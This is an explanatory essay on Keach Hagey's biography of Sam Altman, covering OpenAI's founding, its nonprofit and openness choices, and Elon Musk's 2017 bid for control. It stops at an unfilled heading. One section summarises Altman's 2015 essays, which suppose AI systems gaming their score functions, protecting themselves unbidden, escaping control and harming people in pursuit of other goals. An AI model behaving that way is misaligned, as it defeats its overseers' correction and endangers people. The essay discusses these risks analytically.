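# Keach Hagey's account of OpenAI's founding and Elon Musk's departure

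## What is The Optimist, and how does it explain the founders' fear of Google DeepMind?

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It covers OpenAI's founding and Elon Musk's departure at length. The founders launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation with no owners whose assets must serve its stated purpose. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, for everyone's benefit. Musk, OpenAI's best-known early backer, left in February 2018 after a fight over control and later sued. A jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026.

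Keach Hagey explains why anyone wanted an organisation like OpenAI by going back years before 2015, to DeepMind and its first investors. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014.

### The book and its sources

Hagey is a Wall Street Journal reporter who covers the intersection of media and technology. She was part of the team behind the Facebook Files, a Journal series that won Polk and Loeb awards, and she investigated Google's advertising business. Before that, according to the notes to her interview on the podcast Keen On America, she led the team covering the power struggle at the media company Viacom. Her first book, *The King of Content*, was about Sumner Redstone's battle to keep control of Viacom and CBS. That experience is useful for writing about OpenAI, because much of its early history is also a dispute over who would be in charge.

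The biography grew out of a profile, "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader", which Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin published in the Journal in spring 2023. Altman did not want a book. According to the Washington Free Beacon's review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, he disliked "the warping of history" that comes from pinning a company or a movement on one person, and he thought a biography "a decade or two premature". The first objection is a fair one to any account of OpenAI's founding, which involved many people.

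Altman cooperated all the same and let Hagey interview him. She conducted more than 250 interviews, including with his family, friends, teachers and mentors. Publishers Weekly notes that Altman mostly equivocated when she asked how turning OpenAI into a for-profit company squared with its early wish to avoid an AI arms race. Hagey also talked to the investor Peter Thiel, who is very important to the background. Kirkus Reviews quotes him telling her that Altman should be treated as "more of a messiah figure".

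Neither the publisher's description nor these reviews name Musk among Hagey's interviewees, so the safest assumption is that the book draws his side of the story mainly from documents and other people's memories.

### The founders in early 2015

Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, where he had succeeded co-founder Paul Graham. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Greg Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and was close to leaving. Ilya Sutskever was a research scientist at Google, already well known for his work on neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie most modern AI.

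One of the four worked for the company the others would soon set out to counter, and another, Musk, had invested in DeepMind.

### How DeepMind found its backers

Hagey's chain begins with Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a mentor to Altman. Thiel funded the Singularity Institute and its conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute was a small nonprofit built around the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who argues that a machine much smarter than people would kill everyone if it were built under anything like present conditions. Hagey introduces Yudkowsky at the start of her book.

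This connection was partly public. A New Atlantis reporter at the 2009 Summit saw Thiel and Yudkowsky on the same panel, moderated by Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute. Thiel told the audience that once he had learned about the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day rapidly surpass human intelligence, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old Londoner who had gone from designing games to neuroscience, came to the Summit the next year. A profile carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes him walking to the podium in San Francisco in August 2010, starting a sentence about what he meant to build, and stalling before he said "AGI". *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk, "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", and one on measuring intelligence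 by Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

Accounts of what happened offstage rely on people's memories. In Hagey's account, DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Summit. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, has the same sequence, as retold in Millicosm's *Book Review*: Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit to look for seed money and introduced him to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, who invested. The agreement between two biographers with different subjects is some evidence for this sequence, though both probably relied on the recollections of the same few people.

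In 2010, Hassabis's pitch was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He recalled at Stanford that people "were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). Thiel seems to have liked the pitch partly because of that confusion. Another review of Mallaby's biography, the LessWrong post *Book review*, says Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 because DeepMind was so plainly a contrarian bet. By late 2012, it says, he had given up on investing more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind's money grew tight. Hassabis was not keen on joining Google, but he disliked fundraising more.

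Musk's money came with a different motive, at least as he and Hassabis have told it since. *The control key* (2023), an article in Time magazine, describes a conversation between them in the SpaceX canteen. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war, an asteroid or a collapse of civilisation wiped out humanity on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. The investment is well established, but the motive is slightly less certain because the accounts of it came after a decade in which Musk had made AI danger one of his public causes.

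A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, who ran Google. It is unclear whether that conversation started Google's interest. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk later tried to persuade Hassabis not to sell to Google. The sale went through in 2014 for more than $500 million. The company whose work Musk's stake may have given him a view into was now a division of one of the world's richest companies.

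### A machine with the wrong goal

By then the standard text on this worry was *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine more capable than people could escape their control. The book influenced Altman, who called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in an early 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He also wrote there that superhuman machine intelligence, a stage beyond AGI, was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

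Altman argues that most AI development involves a fitness function, a score that the program tries to make as high as possible. He says he learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach a high score in ways their makers did not foresee. Survival is likely to help with a great many goals, so a capable machine may end up protecting itself even if nobody told it to. Most goals could also make use of resources that people are using now, so a machine indifferent to people could wipe them out while pursuing another goal. Altman compares this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them.

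The danger comes from speed rather than malice. If machines improved slowly and visibly, their makers would have time to notice a badly chosen goal and change it. Altman thought progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", though he allowed that it might also be gradual. He acknowledged that forty years of research had brought little progress on the problems that seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity. But he suggested that a few algorithms might produce creativity if they had enough compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. He did not claim to know how close researchers were: "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away."

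In the second essay, reprinted with the first in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman called for government regulation. A new agency would watch for groups making unusual progress, and companies would periodically show it their current capabilities but would not have to disclose their methods. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and get human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to follow a rule against harming humanity, and it could detect rival systems but not act against them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine.

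### One company in possession

Even a machine that does exactly what its owner asks could pose a problem, because it would give its owner a research staff, a workforce and perhaps an army that nobody else could match. Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* imagines the decisive moment as ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch, and asks whether any one company or research group should decide humanity's fate.

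This danger and the danger of a wrong goal call for different remedies, though people often confused them. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay written days after OpenAI's launch, distinguishes the two. If AI climbs slowly from below human level to above it, there will be many roughly equal systems that people can adjust as they go, and the pressing question is who controls them. Sharing the technology widely makes good sense in that case. Bostrom feared a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from being about as clever as a cow to far surpassing humans within a month. Nobody, including its owner, would control such a system, and giving more people the means to build one would not help.

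Google DeepMind could prompt both fears because Hassabis had announced on a public stage that AGI was his aim, and Google could pay for the compute. But Hassabis had also thought about the risk, and was the one who had warned Musk about it.

The guest list of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, supports the same point. The Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, held the conference from 2 to 5 January 2015, without press and with a rule against repeating what anyone said. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), all three DeepMind founders sat on the organising committee. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a Sunday session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel. Sutskever is in the group photograph, but the caption does not list Altman or Brockman.

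An open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI came from the same circle that month. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's three founders among the signatories. On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for the institute to distribute as research grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, carried in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). Most of the money was to go to technical research, and CSER (2015) said that people anywhere in the world could apply.

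These records show that Musk took the danger of a wrong goal seriously and was willing to pay for work on it, but not that he feared Google in particular. In January 2015 he signed letters alongside DeepMind's founders.

The best evidence for that fear is Musk's falling-out with Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times story, places it at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Musk argued that machines would destroy humanity. Page defended a future in which digital minds flourish, and called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". If Musk reported the exchange fairly, he objected to an owner who might not mind if humans lost out to machines. Isaacson, however, dates the argument to 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. If that is right, it could explain why Musk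 opposed the sale. If the argument happened in 2015, it followed the Puerto Rico gift and Altman's essays, and can only have hardened a view Musk already held.

### What Hagey infers about Altman

In Hagey's account, alarm about DeepMind's progress spread from Yudkowsky's circle to Thiel, and then through private conversations to Altman, who would help start OpenAI. Thiel and Altman both spoke to her, and there is no particular reason to doubt that they had such conversations. But she infers that the conversations shaped Altman's fears, which is harder to establish than who invested in what.

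Altman's essays give it some indirect support. He doesn't name Google or DeepMind, but one of the two results he says were better than he had expected is software that beat humans at video games it had never seen, using only the screen and the controls. This describes DeepMind's best-known work at the time, so he was evidently following the laboratory, regardless of who had pointed him to it.

The acknowledgements in Altman's blog post suggest that Yudkowsky's ideas also reached him through people other than Thiel. Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later joined OpenAI. Another is Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel is not on the list, though a mentor can shape someone's thinking without reading a blog post. Still, by early 2015 Altman was in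 direct contact with Yudkowsky's colleagues and did not depend on Thiel for their ideas.

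## How was OpenAI founded in 2015, and why as a nonprofit that promised openness?

In early 2015, around the time Altman was writing his essays on machine intelligence, he and Musk began having dinner together every Wednesday in the Bay Area. Hagey and three Wall Street Journal colleagues describe the dinners in a February 2025 article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. The two men talked about how the world might end and where they might have to flee. They agreed that a likely cause was AI that became smarter than people and impossible to control. Altman was fourteen years younger and saw Musk as a hero, but through Y Combinator he could offer money, contacts and spare office space.

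### Altman's "Manhattan Project"

Much of what happened next is known from emails that came out years later, during Musk's lawsuit. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and if the project worked, the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

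A lot depends on Altman's premise that nobody can stop AI. If he is right, a new laboratory mostly affects who builds it first. But if governments or companies could slow AI down, a well-funded new competitor would make that harder. Altman promised that the project would support regulation, but he gave Musk no reason for ruling out a halt.

On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman had also changed his mind about pay. The May version would have given the researchers a financial reason to hurry. They would now get a salary and Y Combinator equity, so their earnings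 would not depend on what they built.

This plan did not promise openness. Altman wrote only that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. Musk's whole reply was "Agree on all".

If Metz and colleagues have the date right, Musk quarreled with Page at the birthday party a month later, so the quarrel cannot have given Musk the idea of a rival laboratory.

### The Rosewood dinner and the search for researchers

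A few weeks after the party, Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Brockman and Sutskever were among the guests. In a blog post that places the dinner in August, Brockman writes that everyone came with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had a crisp vision of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit.

The obvious objection to starting OpenAI was that Google was too far ahead. According to a summary on Summify of a later podcast interview with Brockman, he and Altman knew competing would be hard but found no definite reason why it was impossible. Founders often start companies on that basis, though it is a weak one for such a large undertaking.

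In *Greg*, a blog post praising Brockman as the ideal co-founder, Altman describes driving him home. Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, then said he was in and spent the rest planning logistics. Altman and Musk had day jobs, so Brockman recruited the team, made the offers, ordered supplies and cleaned up after meals. A tribute is bound to be generous, but the emails support this one, since Brockman was the one sending Musk the draft announcement, the offer letters and the salary figures.

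But he could not provide scientific leadership. By his own account, the project still needed a technical visionary, and Sutskever filled that role. According to the notes to Audioboom's *The Founding of OpenAI*, Hagey says in an interview that hiring Sutskever away from Google signalled the new lab's potential. His joining would have helped persuade other researchers to leave secure jobs, since they would want to know who else was going.

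Brockman also took the researchers he wanted on a trip to Napa before anyone had a formal offer. According to the Summify summary, the trip was meant to solve a "symmetry problem", presumably that each candidate was waiting for the others to commit. The podcast's own page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, credits the trip with a three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed ever since. This may make the plan sound a little better than it was, as founders often remember their early plans too favorably.

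Brockman tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei, then at Google, and one of Amodei's housemates. Hagey and Berber Jin report this in a March 2026 Journal article that To Vima also carried. Amodei joined in mid-2016, after seeing whom OpenAI had hired.

Google fought to keep Sutskever. Brockman later cited "the numbers they threw at Ilya" when warning what the company might offer another researcher. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to the whole team the next day. DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had firmly agreed to join, and Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. Musk offered to call anyone still unsure and said this was now his top priority, so he contributed much more to recruiting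 than his name.

### The launch and the billion dollars

The announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), named Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It also listed seven other founding members, including Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The team then began working in Brockman's apartment, which is probably why the notes to one of Hagey's interviews on Audioboom put the founding in January 2016.

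The statement also said the funders had committed $1 billion. They were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, as OpenAI (2024) recounted in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a reply to his lawsuit. But on 22 November Musk told them they needed a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

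Hagey and her colleagues write that Musk pledged most of OpenAI's promised funding of up to $1 billion. The email is consistent with that, since a promise to make up the difference would cover most of the money if the others gave modestly. But the $1 billion figure was meant more to impress researchers and rivals than to set a budget. OpenAI warned in its launch statement that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, and the donors ended up giving far less than $1 billion. Even small pledges were unreliable. In an email asking Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, for money, Brockman said he was personally donating $100,000, but he never did, according to the trial coverage in TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*.

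### Taking away the profit motive

An ordinary company's shareholders can press its directors for returns or replace them. If such a company came close to AGI, its shareholders would gain from releasing it quickly. A nonprofit has no owners to apply that pressure. OpenAI's founders wrote in the launch statement that they wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They argued that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest.

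Hagey explains the choice similarly. The notes to her interviews describe OpenAI as a lab outside the profit motive and a counterweight to DeepMind, which Audioboom's *FOUNDING OPENAI* describes as "driven by profit". That description fits Google better than it fits Hassabis. An investigation of Altman, which a reader shared on Readwise, makes a stronger claim, that the board had a duty to put the safety of humanity above the company's success and even its survival.

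But profit is only one reason to hurry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, though no shareholder was asking him for it. People who think a rival's victory would be a disaster have a strong motive to race, and OpenAI's nonprofit structure didn't remove that motive.

It also did not settle who would judge what was safe. In an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, when the project was still called YC AI, Altman proposed that the board decide. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

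This is the most concrete safety measure in the founders' emails from that year. It would have stopped a researcher from publishing something dangerous on his own authority and given the decision to people with no financial stake in the result. But the three people who led and funded the lab would also have chosen the outsiders meant to balance them. The rule also covered only release, not development, so OpenAI could have built a dangerous system without asking the board.

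In his reply, Musk ignored the consent rule. He wanted the organisation to be independent of Y Combinator but supported by it, and he disliked the pay scheme. He thought that a salary from the nonprofit together with Y Combinator stock would confuse people's incentives, and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" instead. A C corp is the usual form of American company, with shareholders and no limit on profits. Musk did not explain how the two bodies would divide the work. Presumably the company would have hired people and paid them in its own stock while the nonprofit looked after the mission.

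In December 2024, with the lawsuit under way, OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* and stated in a heading that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. He did question it, but only in three sentences. The only fault he named was the mix of a nonprofit salary and Y Combinator stock, and he seems to have dropped the matter quickly. On 8 December 2015 he sent Altman his own draft of the announcement's opening, which called OpenAI a nonprofit free of any obligation to generate financial returns. OpenAI's publication also includes a July 2017 text message in which Brockman reports Musk saying that the nonprofit had definitely been the right structure early on. The email is decent evidence that Musk had no objection in principle to a company, but weak evidence that he opposed the form OpenAI took.

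He did win on OpenAI's independence. According to TechYes, Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI was originally meant to be a research arm of Y Combinator. Independence meant that it would not be a subsidiary of an organisation that one of its co-chairs ran.

### Could a nonprofit afford it?

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so the founders were betting that they would not need as much money as selling shares could raise. This was a reasonable bet in 2015 and 2016. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were worth having but mattered less. If he was right, a lab with fifty excellent researchers and a modest budget could compete with Google. The founders changed their minds about compute in 2017, which led to the argument over who would control a for-profit OpenAI.

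Even the researchers were expensive. OpenAI first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year, and added $100,000 the day after the launch in return for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. Brockman's notes on rival pay, from February 2016, show what it was up against:

- Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year.
- Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI wanted from Google, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.
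- DeepMind, rather surprisingly, had offered Schulman only $250,000.

OpenAI had no stock of its own, so it offered staff stock in other companies. Founding staff received 0.25% of each batch of Y Combinator start-ups, and new recruits could take their $125,000 bonus in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. Brockman estimated that a bonus taken in stock might be worth about $750,000 by the time it became liquid, which would take eight years. Musk had criticised this arrangement in November, but two days later he suggested offering SpaceX stock. When Brockman asked whether to raise the offers, Musk told him to do so.

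The arrangement did keep one part of Altman's June plan: the researchers could get rich, but not by selling AGI.

### Why share the research?

Openness had a different purpose, which was to keep AGI from having only one owner. If OpenAI published its papers and code, other groups could build what it had built. Many systems would then have similar abilities, and if one person misused theirs, the others could hold it in check. Brockman made this argument in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a Wired fact-checker and sent to Musk for approval. He added that he wouldn't claim OpenAI had all the answers.

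The argument works only if the systems stay roughly equal, and there were two reasons to doubt that they would. One was Bostrom's hard takeoff, which would leave a single system far ahead of the rest. The other was that a published method is most useful to whoever has the most computers to run it on, which was probably Google. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks; OpenAI had 600. Publishing everything might therefore have strengthened the company that OpenAI was founded to counter.

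The founders' public promises were also milder than many people remember. They said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. In his draft of 8 December, Musk wrote of disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible, and Altman kept that phrase in his revision. In the published version, the founders instead said they believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", which expresses a hope about who will eventually have the technology but does not commit OpenAI to giving away any particular system.

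Both the nonprofit form and the openness helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Academic scientists are used to publishing, and a lab that let them publish and claimed to work for humanity could offer something to counter Google's money. On launch day, Altman reported that the team was joking about DeepMind's offers, which lacked the appeal of "do the right thing".

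Altman later gave a different account. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he said the pitch was "just come build AGI", an idea so heretical at the time that it put off almost everyone except the most original people. This is probably partly true, since Hassabis had used a similar pitch five years earlier. But Altman said it when OpenAI was trying to become a for-profit company, and it suited him to remember a pitch that had nothing to do with being a nonprofit. The emails from 2015 suggest that the ambition, the moral appeal and the extra $100,000 all mattered.

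### Less open as AGI approached

About three weeks after the launch, the founders were discussing when to stop sharing. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email from someone whose name is redacted in the published version. The writer warned that open-sourcing AI would not by itself solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to the Slate Star Codex essay on the subject.

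Sutskever largely accepted the objection. He replied that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, therefore, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

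OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange is good evidence of that, but it is also unflattering to OpenAI. A recruit or donor who read the launch statement in December 2015 would not have guessed that Sutskever, the research director, saw openness partly as a temporary recruiting tool. Sutskever also gave no test for deciding when AGI was close enough to stop being open.

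The founders made some of this view public. In his March 2016 answers for Wired, Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He wrote that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Musk approved the wording. This caution predated the promise of openness. Altman had wanted to decide case by case in June 2015 and had proposed the board's veto in November, but the launch statement left out these reservations.

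Open Philanthropy (2017), a large grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, welcomed the shift. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at the launch on distributing AI broadly. It thought this might reduce the risk, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might also prove important to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material consistent with this more cautious view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

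Open Philanthropy had close ties to the lab it was judging. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and said that OpenAI staff had reviewed its explanation before publication. Still, it was paying mainly for influence over a lab it expected to be important, which is some evidence that it considered the question unsettled.

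Hagey and Jin's 2026 article describes an argument in that house, on San Francisco's Delano Avenue, in early 2016. Brockman said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted the wisdom of broadcasting the most bullish views, and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was developing. The dispute was about warning people rather than publishing dangerous research. Brockman later came to see it as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival company that Amodei and others left to found. Hagey and Jin relied on interviews with people at both companies ten years later, so the rivalry may have made them remember the disagreement as sharper than it was.

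A later dispute in the same article shows how broadly "for everyone" could be interpreted. In autumn 2017 an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the lab might help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman proposed the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

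## Why did Musk leave OpenAI in February 2018?

According to Hagey, Musk left because he lost a fight with Altman for control of OpenAI. Her February 2025 Journal history, carried by To Vima and written with Berber Jin, Dana Mattioli and Josh Dawsey, draws on conversations with more than a dozen people familiar with the two men's relationship. OpenAI's researchers realised in 2017 that they would need far more money than a nonprofit could raise. The leaders agreed to explore a for-profit company, but Musk demanded majority control and the role of chief executive. Altman persuaded Brockman to back him instead, and Brockman won over Sutskever.

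Her book apparently puts more weight on Musk's character. According to Publishers Weekly, Hagey describes Altman persuading board members that Musk would be too difficult to work with. The notes to her Keen On America interview attribute both the founding with Musk and the split to Altman's skill as a salesman. According to Audioboom's summary of another interview, she says Musk tried and failed to take control of OpenAI or merge it with Tesla.

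Most of the documents relevant to Musk's departure come from OpenAI, which published them in December 2024 and January 2026 while Musk was suing it. Musk wrote or received many of the emails, so he could have exposed a false one. The bigger risk is that OpenAI left out messages that would help him.

### The price of keeping up with DeepMind

In February 2016 Sutskever thought ideas mattered more than computers. The next month DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Sutskever later estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, more than eight times as many as OpenAI owned.

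By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and he explained why in an update to Musk that OpenAI later published. A big computer cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time but could not make a single large experiment run faster, so a university group could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of GPUs, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in about the same time as an ordinary one. As a result, he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI's own experiments on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, each used more than a thousand processor cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side.

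Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but Sutskever saw reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

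He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, so the speed of their computers limits what they can discover. He admitted that several key ideas were still missing but expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, much as physicists would make discoveries with a big enough particle accelerator.

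This argument is weaker than it sounds, because past breakthroughs can't show that the next one only needs faster machines. Some of Sutskever's forecasts were also badly wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and said OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a neural network, by the end of August. The $10 billion figure also looks low, since Altman's Stargate data-centre project, announced in 2025, has a headline budget fifty times as large. But Sutskever was right that compute would matter much more, and the founders acted on his estimate.

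OpenAI would not face large bills for some time, and a donor like Musk could easily have paid for the 5,000 GPUs. Even in November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed up the work at that point. The founders were mostly arguing about who would own a much bigger organisation later.

### All four considered a company

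On 13 July, Brockman and Sutskever proposed to Musk that OpenAI merge with a hardware start-up, which Brockman named in his texts as Cerebras. Sutskever thought the company's chip design could put OpenAI far ahead if it worked and OpenAI had exclusive access to it. The conversation then turned to OpenAI's structure. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed.

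A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and become a government project at an unspecified later date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk wrote, "This is the triggering event".

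Altman was also interested. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial, reports that Altman discussed splitting the shares equally among the four men that August, and that Musk rejected the idea. On a call in September, Musk said he had never heard of a "B-corp" until Altman mentioned it. The founders used this term for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose.

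Both sides in the lawsuit have quoted the notes of that call. Musk's lawyers used his phrase "essentially philanthropic endeavor" to argue that he wanted OpenAI to stay charitable. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes a longer extract, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". He wanted to keep the moral high ground, and he said the nonprofit should still exist in some form. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. After that, it is hard to argue that Musk opposed a for-profit OpenAI in 2017.

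### Musk's terms

Musk wanted most of the shares. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Altman's 2026 testimony that Musk had at one point suggested 90 percent. Musk pointed out that his initial majority would shrink as other investors came in.

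Musk also wanted to be chief executive. In *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla says this explains the whole dispute. According to Brockman and Sutskever, though, Musk said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

OpenAI also says that Musk needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, that lacking control had hurt him in the past, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The first two are plausible reasons for wanting a majority of the shares and votes. All three come from OpenAI's retelling of conversations, so they are less certain than what Musk put in writing.

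Musk stated his position most clearly in an email to Sutskever on 13 September about the new company's board. The common shareholders would elect three directors, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. The first round of investors, overwhelmingly Musk himself, would appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve members or, more likely, sixteen.

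Musk would start with four of seven seats, or 57 percent. If the board decided ordinary matters by simple majority, he could no longer win a vote alone once an eighth director joined, because four votes out of eight would be a tie. At sixteen members, his four votes would be 25 percent, which he called his minimum comfort level.

However, the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant six votes on a board of seven. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore stop the board from growing and keep him in control. Any two of the three founders could also block a new director, but this veto helped them much less, because Musk would still control the board without an eighth director. The same rule applied to removing directors, so the founders could not vote out his appointees either.

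Musk may not have planned this. He wrote that he was "super tired", that he did not expect to fill his four seats immediately, and that a single vote almost never decides anything on a board of sensible people. Requiring near-unanimity is also a natural way to keep bad directors out. Still, his control would shrink only if he kept agreeing to it. Relying on that required a lot of trust, since he thought the company's board might end up "deciding the fate of the world".

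### The email of 20 September

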